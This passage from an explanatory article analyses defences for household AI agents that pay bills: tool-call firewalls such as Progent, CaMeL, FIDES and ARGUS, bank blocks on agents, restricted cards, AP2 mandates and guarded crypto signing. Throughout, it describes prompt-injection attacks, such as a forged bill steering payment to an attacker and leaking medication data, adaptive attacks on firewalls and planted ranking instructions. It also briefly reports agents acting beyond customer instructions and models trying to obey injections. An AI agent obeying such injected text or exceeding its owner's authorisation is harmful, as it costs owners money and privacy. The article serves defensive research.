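| Add or change a saved payee | Never (the owner does this in the bank's app) |
| Anything else | Never |

Suppose the agent opens the forged bill and the model treats all of it as genuine. The model requests the medical record, and the firewall blocks the request. The model then tries to send 98.70 to the new account, and the firewall blocks the payment because the account number isn't on the list. If the model tries to add the new account to the list, that also fails.

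The agent can still tell the owner that it couldn't pay, or it can pay the account already on the list. If it pays, the real supplier receives 98.70, which settles the bill if the family owed that amount and leaves them with a credit if the bill was fake. The medication list stays out of the payment, even if the agent read the record earlier for another reason, because the payment reference has to match the saved customer number.

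The firewall didn't need to detect an attack to do any of this, but it would also refuse the payment if the supplier really had changed banks. Another limitation is that the rules check each call separately, so ten payments of 98.70 to the electricity company would all pass. To limit the number of payments, the firewall would have to keep a record of earlier ones.

### Progent: rules for each tool and its arguments

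A fixed table works for one kind of task. An agent that pays bills in the morning and books a doctor's appointment in the afternoon needs different permissions for each, and few owners would write a new table every time. In the preprint *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the rules for each task. They aim for least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its current task needs.

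Before the agent starts, the model uses the owner's request and the list of tools to write rules on which tools the agent may call and with which arguments (details of the call, such as the recipient or the amount). The model has not yet processed any outside content, so an attacker has had no chance to influence it.

An ordinary program then compares every tool call with the rules. It applies the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the agent gets a message explaining the refusal, so it can try another way to complete the task.

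The rules may have to change as the agent learns more. After each tool call, a model decides whether an update might be needed, without seeing the result of the call. If it decides that one might be, it then reads the result and proposes new rules. This is the point where an attacker's text can influence them. Progent therefore passes the proposal to a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions fits inside another. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules P allow, and A(P′) the set that the new rules allow, the solver checks whether

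A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If this holds, the new rules permit nothing that the old ones didn't, and Progent adopts them automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion, and somebody has to approve it. Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. In their tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions.

The guarantee limits permissions but doesn't ensure that the remaining ones are right. The owner's request to pay a bill doesn't include an account number, so the first rules might allow payments to any account. After the agent reads the forged bill, the model's next update might reasonably restrict payments to the account printed on it. Because this update narrows the permissions, Progent would adopt it without approval, and the agent could then pay only the attacker's account. If the first rules had allowed no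 payments, adding that account would expand the permissions and require approval. The household's protection would therefore depend on which first rules the model wrote.

### CaMeL: a plan fixed from the owner's request

CaMeL, a 2025 system whose developers include two of AgentDojo's creators, sets the agent's sequence of steps before any outside text arrives. One language model reads only the owner's request and turns it into a short program. For the electricity bill, the program might open the email, extract the amount and the payee, and send the payment. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program one step at a time.

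CaMeL uses a second model, which has no tools, to read the bill. This model can return an amount and an account number, but it can't add a step to the program. If the bill contains an instruction to fetch the medication list, the agent won't look it up, because no step in the program opens the medical record.

The forged account number still gets through as a value, so CaMeL tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks the tags before every tool call. A policy might allow a payment if the account number came from the owner or the saved-payee list, and stop it if the number came from an email. When untrusted content has to determine an important action, CaMeL asks the owner to endorse it, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

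CaMeL's separation is stronger than Progent's, because Progent checks a call's name and arguments but doesn't track where the arguments came from. But CaMeL is harder to adopt, because developers must rewrite the agent to use it. They can put Progent between an existing agent and its tools.

### FIDES: labels that spread with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Microsoft, describes a third approach, a system called FIDES. The model can still decide its next step as it goes, but every piece of data has one label for trust and another for secrecy, and anything derived from that data inherits both labels.

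A text made from several sources is untrusted if any of them is untrusted. A secrecy label can list the people who may read a source, and only people on every source's list may read the combined text. For example, if the owner and the doctor may read the medical record, and the owner and the supplier may read the bill, then only the owner may read a text made from both.

FIDES can check these labels against two rules before a tool call:

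- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends information somewhere may go ahead only if everyone who will receive it is among the permitted readers.

The second rule would keep the medication list out of the payment reference even if an injection had hijacked the model, because the supplier isn't allowed to read the record.

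Under the trust rule alone, an agent that opened one email could do almost nothing afterwards, because all the model's later decisions would be untrusted. FIDES partly avoids this by storing untrusted data in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. It can still see any trusted data in the same result. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the dates and amounts might be trusted and visible, while the description that a stranger typed stays hidden.

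When the main model needs information from the hidden text, FIDES can send the text to an isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A hijacked isolated model can give the wrong answer, but a yes or no is too short to carry an injected instruction, so a policy can allow the main model to act on the answer.

Whether the forged bill gets paid depends on how strict the policy is. The isolated model could extract the account number into a variable, and the main model could request a payment using that variable. The payment would reach the attacker if the policy required only that the decision to pay be trusted. Requiring a trusted recipient as well would block it, but it would also block every genuine payment whose account number came from a bill.

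### When only the bill gives the recipient

All three designs have the same problem. The owner has asked for a payment, so the payment itself is legitimate, but the bill that names the recipient is untrusted. A firewall can take the recipient from a list the owner made earlier, check the bill's recipient against an independent source, or ask the owner.

A saved-payee list is the most dependable of these for regular bills, because the check only compares two numbers. The agent uses the bill only to work out which saved payee to pay. A fixed format like those of Costa and colleagues could enforce this by requiring the isolated model to answer with one entry from the list. With 16 payees, a forged bill could then influence the choice of recipient by at most four bits of information (2⁴ = 16). It might cause the agent to pay the water company instead of the electricity company, but it couldn't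 add a payee to the list. The list can't help with a first payment to a plumber or with a supplier that has changed banks.

For those cases, the firewall could consult a source that the attacker can't write to. It might retrieve the account number from the supplier's website, at an address that the owner saved before the bill arrived. It shouldn't rely on a link or telephone number on the bill, or on a second email confirming the change, because these may come from the attacker. A web search by the agent isn't suitable either, since it returns more untrusted content. This check can authenticate a new account, which a list can't do, but only when a suitable source exists.

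The firewall can ask the owner, who may remember something that isn't in its records, such as hiring a plumber. But an owner who looks at a forged bill has the same false information as the agent, and is likely to say yes to a question such as "Pay your electricity bill of 98.70?" The firewall would help more by reporting from its own records that the family has never paid this account and that earlier bills went to a different one. Costa and colleagues also warn that frequent questions can cause confirmation fatigue and that attackers can manipulate the person answering.

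It makes sense to check the list first, then an independent source, and to ask the owner only when neither settles the question. Most months, a household would then get no questions about its regular bills.

A list of permitted tools can't distinguish a real electricity payment from a false service charge that an attacker has added to the bill, because both use the payment tool. ARGUS, which Weng and colleagues built for tasks like this, tries to determine whether the evidence the agent has justifies the payment.

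ARGUS first has a model derive three limits from the owner's request, to stop outside text from changing the task. It then keeps a graph of which text led to which action. When the bill arrives, a model marks each passage as benign or anomalous, partly by checking whether earlier trusted material supports it. The note about a service charge has no such support, so the model marks it as anomalous. The agent can still read the note but can't use it to justify a payment.

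When the agent proposes a payment, another model call traces the amount and the account number back to the passages they came from. If either came from an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same value. It also checks the whole action against the three limits. If a check fails, ARGUS blocks the payment and gives the agent a hint about what to verify, so the agent can retry and pay only the real bill.

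Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 40 tasks, each with eight types of attack, using GPT-4o-mini for both the agent and the checks. ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8% and completion of ordinary tasks from 92.5% to 87.5%. With a defence that only restricted the agent to a list of tools, 8.8% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 65.0% of tasks. The people who had written the attacks then rewrote them with full knowledge of ARGUS and of how it had blocked each one, which raised the success rate against ARGUS to 5.9%. This result is encouraging, but the final test ran each rewritten attack only once, and a determined attacker would keep revising.

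ARGUS also relies on model calls for its judgements, so it isn't a reference monitor, and an attacker can write text aimed at those calls. Even when the calls work properly, a completely forged invoice defeats it. If the attacker's bank account is the only one in the evidence, everything the agent has read supports the payment. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest signed records and checks on the issuer, which are forms of independent source. ARGUS is therefore useful against a false note added to a real bill, but the household still needs the saved-payee list to deal with the forged account number.

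### Results and how far to trust them

The table gives the main results for the three firewall designs. Arrows run from the undefended agent to the defended one.

| Test | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, developers' test | o3 | None with CaMeL, within the attacks it is meant to stop | 84% → 77% |
| FIDES, developers' test | GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 98.8% → 52.5% (banking only) |
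| Progent, developers' test | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Progent, repeat by Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% (under attack) |
| Progent, rewritten attacks by Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 7.7% | Loss of at most 7 points across models |

CaMeL's loss of seven points was measured with o3, a strong reasoning model from OpenAI, so weaker models may lose more. When Ma and colleagues compared ten defences, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of their five main models. In its developers' test, CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

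The FIDES result shows how a strict rule can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes in the areas that matter most here. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, but the rule blocks the payment once the agent has read that file. Hiding data in variables still helped FIDES complete more banking tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules, which completed only 37.5%. Stronger models may widen this gap. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same rules, on average across all four settings.

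AgentDojo doesn't come with the labels FIDES needs, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The zero for FIDES therefore shows that its rules stop these attacks when the labels are right, but this test can't measure how often a developer would get the labels wrong.

In Progent's own test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate an owner who agrees to everything, which makes the fall in attack success to 1.0% more impressive. The first set of rules provided most of the protection, reducing attack success to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the first rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. But the experimenters assumed that the reviewer would refuse to add a malicious address to the list of recipients, and an owner with a forged bill has no easy way to tell that the address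 is malicious.

These tests mostly used AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Text filters had also done well against fixed attacks before adaptive ones broke them, so Narisetty and colleagues repeated the Progent test with their own attack. They presented the malicious action as a harmless step that the owner had already authorised, to try to get the model that writes Progent's rules to allow it. This attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack.

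This is weak evidence that Progent withstands adaptive attackers. An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one may just be a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues think their milder wording probably made the agent itself less likely to obey. They wrote one template by hand and didn't optimise it. They also didn't try an attack that uses only tools the rules allow, which is the obvious way around a firewall.

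The test was also small, with eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, and it used a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the office setting no attack succeeded even without a defence, so a third of the average can't show whether Progent blocks attacks. The bank setting has nine attacker goals, or 72 cases per run. Progent's 1.9% there is one or two successful attacks per run, and the adaptive attack's 3.7% is two or three. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks with the model's randomness set to zero, so they are little evidence of how Progent would do on other tasks. Narisetty and colleagues' company is also building its own security tools on the same principle.

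Ma and colleagues provide better evidence because they repeatedly rewrote their attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences nearly stopped the fixed attack, but rewriting made it work again against all of them except Progent. Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, also tried three adaptive attacks on it, one of them automated, and found only marginal increases in attack success.

A plausible reason for the difference from filters is that an attacker can beat a filter by finding words that it misses, but to beat a firewall the attacker has to do harm through calls that the rules permit. But none of these tests matched the intensive search that Nasr and colleagues used on filters, so a stronger attacker might still do much better.

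Some of the security also comes from agents doing less. When the owner relies on outside text to specify the actions, as in "do everything on my to-do list", Progent often allows only tools that read data. Those rules block injected payments, along with any legitimate payments on the list.

### Remaining gaps

A firewall enforces its rules even when they are wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and adds that hostile tool results may loosen those rules during an update. On a second benchmark, 3.9% of attacks succeeded against Progent, mostly through malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced the rate to zero.

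A household has few payees, so it could reasonably write the payment rules by hand and let a model write the less important ones. Progent supports this by letting a person set fixed rules that take priority over the model's, so the model can't allow anything the fixed rules forbid.

Trust labels can also be wrong from the start. FIDES and CaMeL treat what the owner types as trusted, but an owner might paste in a paragraph from a forged letter. Narisetty and colleagues point out that in the released version of FIDES, data defaults to trusted if someone forgets to label it. Similarly, if the agent copies an account number from a bill into its saved notes, and the developer has labelled the notes as trusted, the number will count as trusted when the agent next reads it.

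Secrets can leak without appearing in any message. Suppose the agent orders from a specialist pharmacy only if the medical record contains a certain diagnosis. The pharmacy can infer the diagnosis from receiving an order, even if the order doesn't mention it. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. FIDES tracks only data that moves directly, so it doesn't prevent these leaks. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule, but it would essentially stop the agent from sending anything public after it had read anything secret. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks, or side channels, in their own system, including one where an attacker triggers an error and learns something from it.

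Many household agents will also operate a bank's website by clicking and typing, which makes payment rules hard to apply. The tool call might be "click at this position on the screen", with no recipient or amount for the firewall to check. Progent doesn't yet cover these agents. When it runs as a separate program in front of a finished agent product, it also misses any tools built into the product. A firewall is effective only if the agent pays through a tool whose calls include the recipient and amount, and has no other way to reach the account.

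Even a complete firewall with correct rules cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. A builder already on the saved-payee list can send an inflated bill that stays under the limit. An attacker can also plant text that persuades an agent to choose a worse product from several legitimate ones, which Shi and colleagues place outside Progent's scope. A firewall on tool calls also doesn't check what the agent tells its owner, such as the false login request in Blue41's demonstration.

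## Limiting what the agent's payment credentials can do

A bank or card issuer can enforce limits that an attacker can't remove by hijacking the agent or altering its software. How much these limits help depends on which credentials the owner has given the agent. If the agent has only a card that works at the electricity company and has a spending cap, a hijacked agent can spend up to the cap there, but an agent with the owner's bank password can do nearly everything the owner can.

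By October 2026 several large US banks were blocking agents that log in with customers' passwords, and payment companies were building narrower credentials for agents. The newest schemes can prove that an owner approved a payment and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the agent picked the right thing to pay for.

### Agents that log in with the owner's password

When an agent logs in with the owner's password, the bank has no reason to apply lower limits, because the login looks like the owner's. The owner also can't cancel the agent's access without changing their own password.

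On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that several large US banks had found agents they hadn't approved inside customers' accounts. The Axios reporter Madison Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases customers had given their username and password to an agent the bank hadn't vetted. In others, she said, agents appeared to have done things the customer never approved, such as calling the bank with a complaint. She also said the agents weren't hacking or draining accounts. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, said most of the activity looked like customers sharing their logins, which may break a bank's terms but isn't a cyberattack.

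The claim that some agents exceeded their instructions comes from unnamed bank sources, according to Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*. Two more unnamed people told Reuters that major banks were blocking agents, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. No confirmed report shows a customer losing money. The evidence for the banks' restrictions is firmer, because several banks and their chief executives have described them publicly. The table combines details from CBS News and two IBTimes UK reports, *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* and *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

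| Institution | Restriction on outside agents | Access it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that use customers' login details | Data sharing through open banking providers |
| Citi | Doesn't let agents log in or make transactions | Read-only access through approved providers |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents' access to customer accounts | Working with AI companies so that a person authorises money leaving an account |
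| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents, though it says it has seen no rogue ones | Not reported |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unapproved agents, including Meta's assistant Muse | Developing a read-only connection |

It is unclear how well banks can enforce these rules. Mother Jones reports that a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell agents apart, and to distinguish an agent acting for its owner from one that has gone rogue. A bank supplier writes in Digital Transactions (2026) that older bots could be recognized by their timing, their path through the website and the fact that they didn't run on the customer's device. The supplier thinks banks can't reliably distinguish a customer from an agent acting for that customer. But a banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials.

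Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company was blocking major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*. He thinks the number is low because few people use agents in their financial lives. But Schwab can only count the agents it detects, so the number could also be low because the company misses most of them.

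Blocking can hurt the owner too. Banks sometimes flag an agent's purchases as unauthorised and lock the customer out of the account, according to TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*.

### Read-only access

In delegated access, the owner logs in on the bank's own page and chooses what to share. The bank then issues the outside service a separate credential, so the service never receives the owner's password. The bank can refuse any request beyond what the owner agreed to, and the owner can cancel the service's credential without affecting their own login.

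Muse connects to bank data through Plaid, a data-sharing company. Mother Jones reports that users sometimes approve Plaid's access on their bank's site and sometimes give Plaid their login details. Only the first method keeps the password away from outside companies, so an owner should check which one a service uses.

Schwab plans to let outside agents retrieve balances and do research, but not move money. The connection will use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. IBTimes UK points out that MCP doesn't make a connection read-only, so the protection depends on the permissions Schwab sets.

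Read-only access would stop the household's agent from paying the forged electricity bill. But it might still tell the owner that the supplier has a new bank account and that 98.70 is due, and the owner might then make the transfer. A hijacked agent could also pass on the family's balances and transactions. Blue41's false login request didn't require payment access either.

### Restricted cards and separate accounts

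An agent that has to pay for things needs a different kind of credential, called a payment token. This is a substitute for a card or account number that the issuer can restrict and cancel separately. For example, the owner could create a virtual card for the electricity company with a limit of 150 a month and a December expiry date, and give the agent only that number.

When a company charges the card, the issuer checks the company's identity, the date and the total spent so far before it takes money from the real account. These checks run on the issuer's computers, so a hijacked agent can't change them. They also apply if a thief copies the card number and uses it without the agent.

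An agent with only this card couldn't pay the forged bill, because the bill asks for a transfer to the attacker's bank account. In *Before the music stops*, Mastercard executives Ohanian and Fanning (2026) describe a similar attack. An agent searching for a hotel in Boston reads a corrupted web page with instructions to send a large sum to an unknown digital wallet. A card that works only at hotels, with a limit close to the cost of the trip, would prevent that transfer.

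The card's monthly limit also stops a hijacked agent from making many small payments, which the firewall's limit of 150 per payment allowed. Restricting the card to one company helps less if that company sells almost everything, because a hijacked agent could buy goods there and have them sent to the attacker. The card issuer generally wouldn't see the delivery address.

The owner can also limit the loss by giving the agent a separate account with little money in it. Robinhood, an investment company, offers agent accounts that isolate funds, set spending limits and include a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. As long as such an account can't borrow or refill itself, a thief can take no more than the balance, even if every other defence fails.

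Card networks have started to build agents into their own systems. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card payments, and Visa has connected its agent payment service to ChatGPT. Ohanian and Fanning present Mastercard's framework as a way to make such purchases safe, but they don't report any measurements of how well it withstands prompt injection.

### Signed agent identity

Banks could tell agents from customers more easily if agents identified themselves with digital signatures. The agent's software holds a secret number called a private key and publishes a matching public key. It signs each request with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact request.

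A bank that recognises an agent's key can give the agent lower limits than its owner, keep a separate record of its actions and cancel its access without cancelling the owner's. But an agent that logs in with the owner's password doesn't need to sign anything, so the bank would still have to find and block such agents by other means.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent is following its owner's wishes. After the household's agent reads the forged bill, it still holds its key and will sign the payment to the attacker. The bank can use the signature to identify the agent, but it needs separate evidence of what the owner authorised.

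### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is meant to supply that evidence. Google introduced the protocol and, in spring 2026, donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. At the same time, Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases that an agent completes while its owner is away. In July, Lumar, a company that scans websites for compatibility with agents, still rated the protocol's adoption as "early pilots" on its page *AP2*.

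AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the owner authorised an agent to buy or pay. The original version, set out in AP2's *Core Concepts*, had three: an Intent Mandate with the owner's instructions for a later purchase, a Cart Mandate with the exact items and price, and a Payment Mandate that showed the card network and issuer that an agent was involved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces these with a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular purchase.

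| Mandate | Who signs | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (original version) | Owner | The owner agreed to let the agent buy within certain limits until a certain time |
| Cart (original version) | Owner | The owner approved these items at this price |
| Payment (original version) | Owner | The owner authorised the payment |
| Open Checkout and Payment (v0.2) | Owner | The owner accepted these conditions and named this agent's key |
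| Closed Checkout and Payment, owner present (v0.2) | Owner | The owner approved this purchase and payment |
| Closed Checkout and Payment, owner absent (v0.2) | Agent | The agent made this purchase, which others can check against the owner's conditions |

When the owner is present, a purchase under version 0.2 works as follows:

1. The merchant sends the agent a signed description of the order, including the price.
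2. The agent prepares the two mandates and passes them to a trusted surface, a program that shows them to the owner without using a language model.
3. The owner approves, and the trusted surface returns the signed mandates to the agent.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the owner's payment details. That company verifies the mandate and returns a credential for this purchase.
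5. The agent gives the merchant the credential and the Checkout Mandate. The merchant checks that the mandate matches its own order, and the merchant's payment processor checks that the credential is for that order.

A cryptographic hash ties the mandates to the order. The hash is a short string calculated from a text, and it changes if the text changes. If a hijacked agent altered the price after the owner approved it, the hash wouldn't match and the merchant would have to refuse the order.

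The hash also helps with privacy. The card network can check the payment without seeing what the owner bought, which matters if the order is from a pharmacy. But someone could calculate the hashes of many likely orders in advance and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires the merchant to use a type of signature that includes randomness, so identical orders produce different hashes.

If the owner is absent, the agent works from the open mandates. For example, an owner might ask for two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000 in total. Under AP2, the agent has to repeat back what it thinks the owner wants, and the owner confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check the purchase against the owner's conditions.

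These checks enforce only the conditions that somebody wrote down. "No more than $1,000" is easy to check, but "near the stage" needs a precise definition, such as a list of seating areas. The original Intent Mandate included the agent's plain-language summary of the owner's request. An owner could sign the summary without noticing that the agent had left something out.

An open mandate also creates a risk of repeated spending. AP2 forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first one was rejected, but the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a hijacked agent might ignore this rule. The rule protects reliably only if the payment company tracks which mandates the agent has already used.

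A verifier may sometimes rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of checking the owner's key. The signature then proves only that the provider vouches for the owner's approval, so the owner depends on the provider's security.

### An attack that leaves every signature valid

AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what its owner wants and chooses a product. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested whether an attacker could influence that choice. They built a shopping system on the original three-mandate version of AP2, with four agents all running Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small 2025 model. In every trial, the user asked for new outdoor basketball shoes.

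In one attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first. The product came first in all ten trials with the instruction and in none of the ten without it. In six of the trials with the instruction, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a brand. In the other four, the product was a partial match, so the instruction's effect is harder to isolate.

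The signatures remained valid because the attacker changed the agent's choice before anyone signed. A Cart Mandate would accurately record that the owner had approved these shoes at this price. But Debi and colleagues measured the product's rank, so the experiment doesn't show how many owners would have bought the shoes.

In the other attack, a dishonest user asked the system for other customers' information. The system disclosed another user's data in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt to retrieve such data in three more. In one typical failure, it accepted the user's claim to be someone else and didn't verify it again. This is an ordinary access-control mistake, which a conventional program can prevent by tying each request to the logged-in account. Version 0.2 should make the mistake less likely because it requires each company's verification to happen in fixed code, even if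 the company also uses a language model.

Ten trials with one request and one model can show that an attack is possible, but they give little evidence of how often it would work with other requests or models. Even for this task, two leaks in ten trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The ranking result is stronger, since ten successes in ten trials imply a true rate of at least about 69%. A newer model might resist such a simple instruction, though a more careful attacker would also write a more effective one.

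An owner can reduce the harm by setting conditions that the merchant or payment company can check. If the open mandate specifies a brand, a shoe size and a maximum price, the planted instruction can only promote a product that meets all three. The agent might still choose a worse pair than it should have, but the owner would get roughly what they asked for at an acceptable price.

### Crypto wallets and conditions that cancel a payment

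Limits matter even more for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts the revocable, limited keys that many web services issue with the private key to a crypto wallet. Whoever has the private key controls the money, and nobody can reverse a completed transaction. Strangers can also see many transactions before they take effect, which gives them time to interfere.

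Suppose an agent is about to exchange $10,000 of one currency for another. A wallet can simulate the trade and show that the owner will receive currency worth $9,900. But an attacker who sees the pending trade can buy the second currency first, which pushes up its price, and then sell at a profit after the agent's trade goes through. The owner receives less than the simulation showed, even though it was accurate when the wallet ran it.

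Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, proposes a defence against such changes. The agent can suggest a transaction but doesn't hold the private key. A separate program called the guard holds it and signs only after these steps:

1. The guard simulates the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records every change to the wallet.
2. It refuses any transaction that breaks a fixed rule, for example by paying someone who isn't on the owner's list or by letting an untrusted program withdraw money later.
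3. A solver, the kind of program that Progent uses to compare rules, checks that the loss is acceptable for any price within 0.5% of the current one.
4. The guard attaches conditions to the transaction, such as the least the wallet must receive, and the solver proves that any result meeting these conditions is also acceptable.
5. The wallet, which is itself a program on the blockchain, carries out the transaction and checks the conditions in one step. If any condition fails, the wallet cancels the whole transaction.

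The definition of an acceptable loss has to separate trading costs from theft. For each asset *a*, let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's holding, πₐ the amount paid to approved payees and pₐ the price. The unexplained loss L and the value V that the wallet gives up in trades are

L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

V = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ)pₐ.

In Ghosh's tests, the guard required that L ≤ 0.03V + $25. It also required that total losses in a session stay within $5,000.

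In the trade above, V is $10,000 and L is $100, below the limit of $325. If a fake exchange returned only $100 worth of currency, L would be $9,900 and the guard would refuse the trade. For a $98.70 payment to an approved electricity company, L is zero because the whole amount reaches an approved payee.

For the $10,000 trade, the attached conditions would cap the wallet's spending at $10,000 and require it to receive at least 99% of the currency it received in the simulation. If an attacker moved the price by 10% before the trade took effect, the wallet would cancel it. The owner would pay a fee for the failed transaction but keep the $10,000.

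### Results for Proof-Gated Signing

Ghosh wrote 260 scripted test cases, 140 harmful and 120 harmless. A case counted as harmful if the attacker gained money or control, whether or not the transaction broke the guard's rules. In 50 of the harmful cases, an attacker changed something between the guard's check and the transaction.

| Defence | Harmful cases prevented | Harmless cases passed | Attacker's total gain |
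|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| Fixed list of permitted operations | 100 of 140 | 100 of 120 | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check only | 81 of 140 | 117 of 120 | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 of 140 | 117 of 120 | $42,000 |

Simulation without the attached conditions failed in all 50 cases where something changed after the check. With the conditions, the attacker gained nothing in all 50. The wallet cancelled 40 of the transactions, and in the other ten the attacker could read the conditions but found no profitable attack that satisfied them.

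All nine failures came from a slow drain, in which the agent made 20 to 30 trades with a dishonest exchange. Each trade lost about 1.8%, which was below the guard's limit of 3% per trade. The $5,000 budget limited the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. However, an attacker who could continue in a new session would get another $5,000 allowance.

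A lower budget would reduce that loss but interrupt more legitimate trading, because ordinary fees and price movements also count towards the budget. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, and the guard passed 183 of the 200. The budget caused nine of the 17 refusals, in three of the five sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. Such a limit would interrupt an agent that trades all day but rarely one that pays a few household bills.

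An audit of Ghosh's first draft found that the guard wrongly treated the amount the agent sent as the amount the payee received, which let a token's owner take a hidden fee out of the payment. The draft's proof relied on the same definition of a payment, so it did not rule out this attack. Ghosh added a condition on the amount the payee receives. In ten test cases of the attack, all succeeded without the condition and none succeeded with it.

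The test suite is the main reason for caution. Ghosh, an independent researcher, designed both the defence and the attacks, so 131 out of 140 doesn't indicate how well the defence would perform against real criminals. A second run of all the cases gave identical results, which shows that the software behaves consistently but isn't an independent replication. The tests also used simplified markets on a local blockchain.

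Ghosh also let two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model, operate the wallet in 20 live episodes. Six of the ten tasks contained injections. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange but proposed sending money to a fake bridge, a service that claims to move funds between blockchains. The guard refused both payments, which were the only attacks it had to block in these trials. According to Haiku's output, it also tried to follow two other injections, but a safety filter in the agent software stopped those attempts before they reached the guard.

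The guard blocked the fake bridge because money left the wallet and nothing came back. A real bridge would look the same to the guard, so the owner would have to approve it in advance. As with saved payees, the protection then depends on the owner putting the right name on the list.

### What the owner has to see before approving

Most of these designs include owner approval, but it only helps if the owner sees the real payment. A hijacked agent could leave the medication list out of its approval request, or describe one payment and then make another.

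A program outside the agent has to display the payment, and the owner's approval has to apply only to what that program displays. In AP2, this program is the trusted surface, defined as a secure interface that doesn't rely on a language model. It should take the amount and payee from the merchant's signed order, because the agent might describe them wrongly. The owner's signature covers the hash of that order, so the agent can't reuse the signature for a different purchase.

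The company that provides the agent may also provide the trusted surface, inside the same app. This setup protects against a hijacked context as long as the agent can't change what the surface displays. It protects less if an attacker has altered the app, so approving large payments in the bank's own app on another device is safer. Even the bank's app isn't enough if a model writes the approval message. Blue41 and Positive Security both got attackers' text into banks' interfaces through the chat assistant.

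A fingerprint or face scan shows that the owner was present, but not that they read the screen. There is little evidence on how often people would approve an agent's bad payment out of habit. Debi and colleagues measured product rankings, Ghosh's tests had no human approver, and Costa and colleagues didn't measure the confirmation fatigue they warn of. The concern is still reasonable, because an owner who approves one payment a day and receives one forged bill in two years will have approved about 730 genuine payments in that time.

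Ghosh's tests of a language model as a reviewer suggest that more information doesn't always help. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed transactions from 60 harmful cases and prevented 58.3% of the attacks, both with and without a simulation of the result. The simulation helped it recognise a fake exchange. But when the attacker planned to change an exchange's software after the check, the model approved two of five attacks without the simulation and all five with it, because the simulated result looked normal. A preview that shows a successful payment could reassure people in the same way, though they may react differently.

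Approval is likely to work better when the owner sees few requests and each one shows what is unusual. For the forged bill, the screen should flag the new account and display the full reference text. The owner might still believe the supplier had changed banks, but would have a good chance of noticing the family's medications in the payment reference.

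## Protecting health records from disclosure and alteration

A spending cap limits how much of its owner's money a hijacked agent can spend, but medical records have no real equivalent. Limiting how much of a record can leave the agent would protect far less, because a single word can reveal a diagnosis. The owner can also cancel a card and get a new number, but can't replace a medical history.

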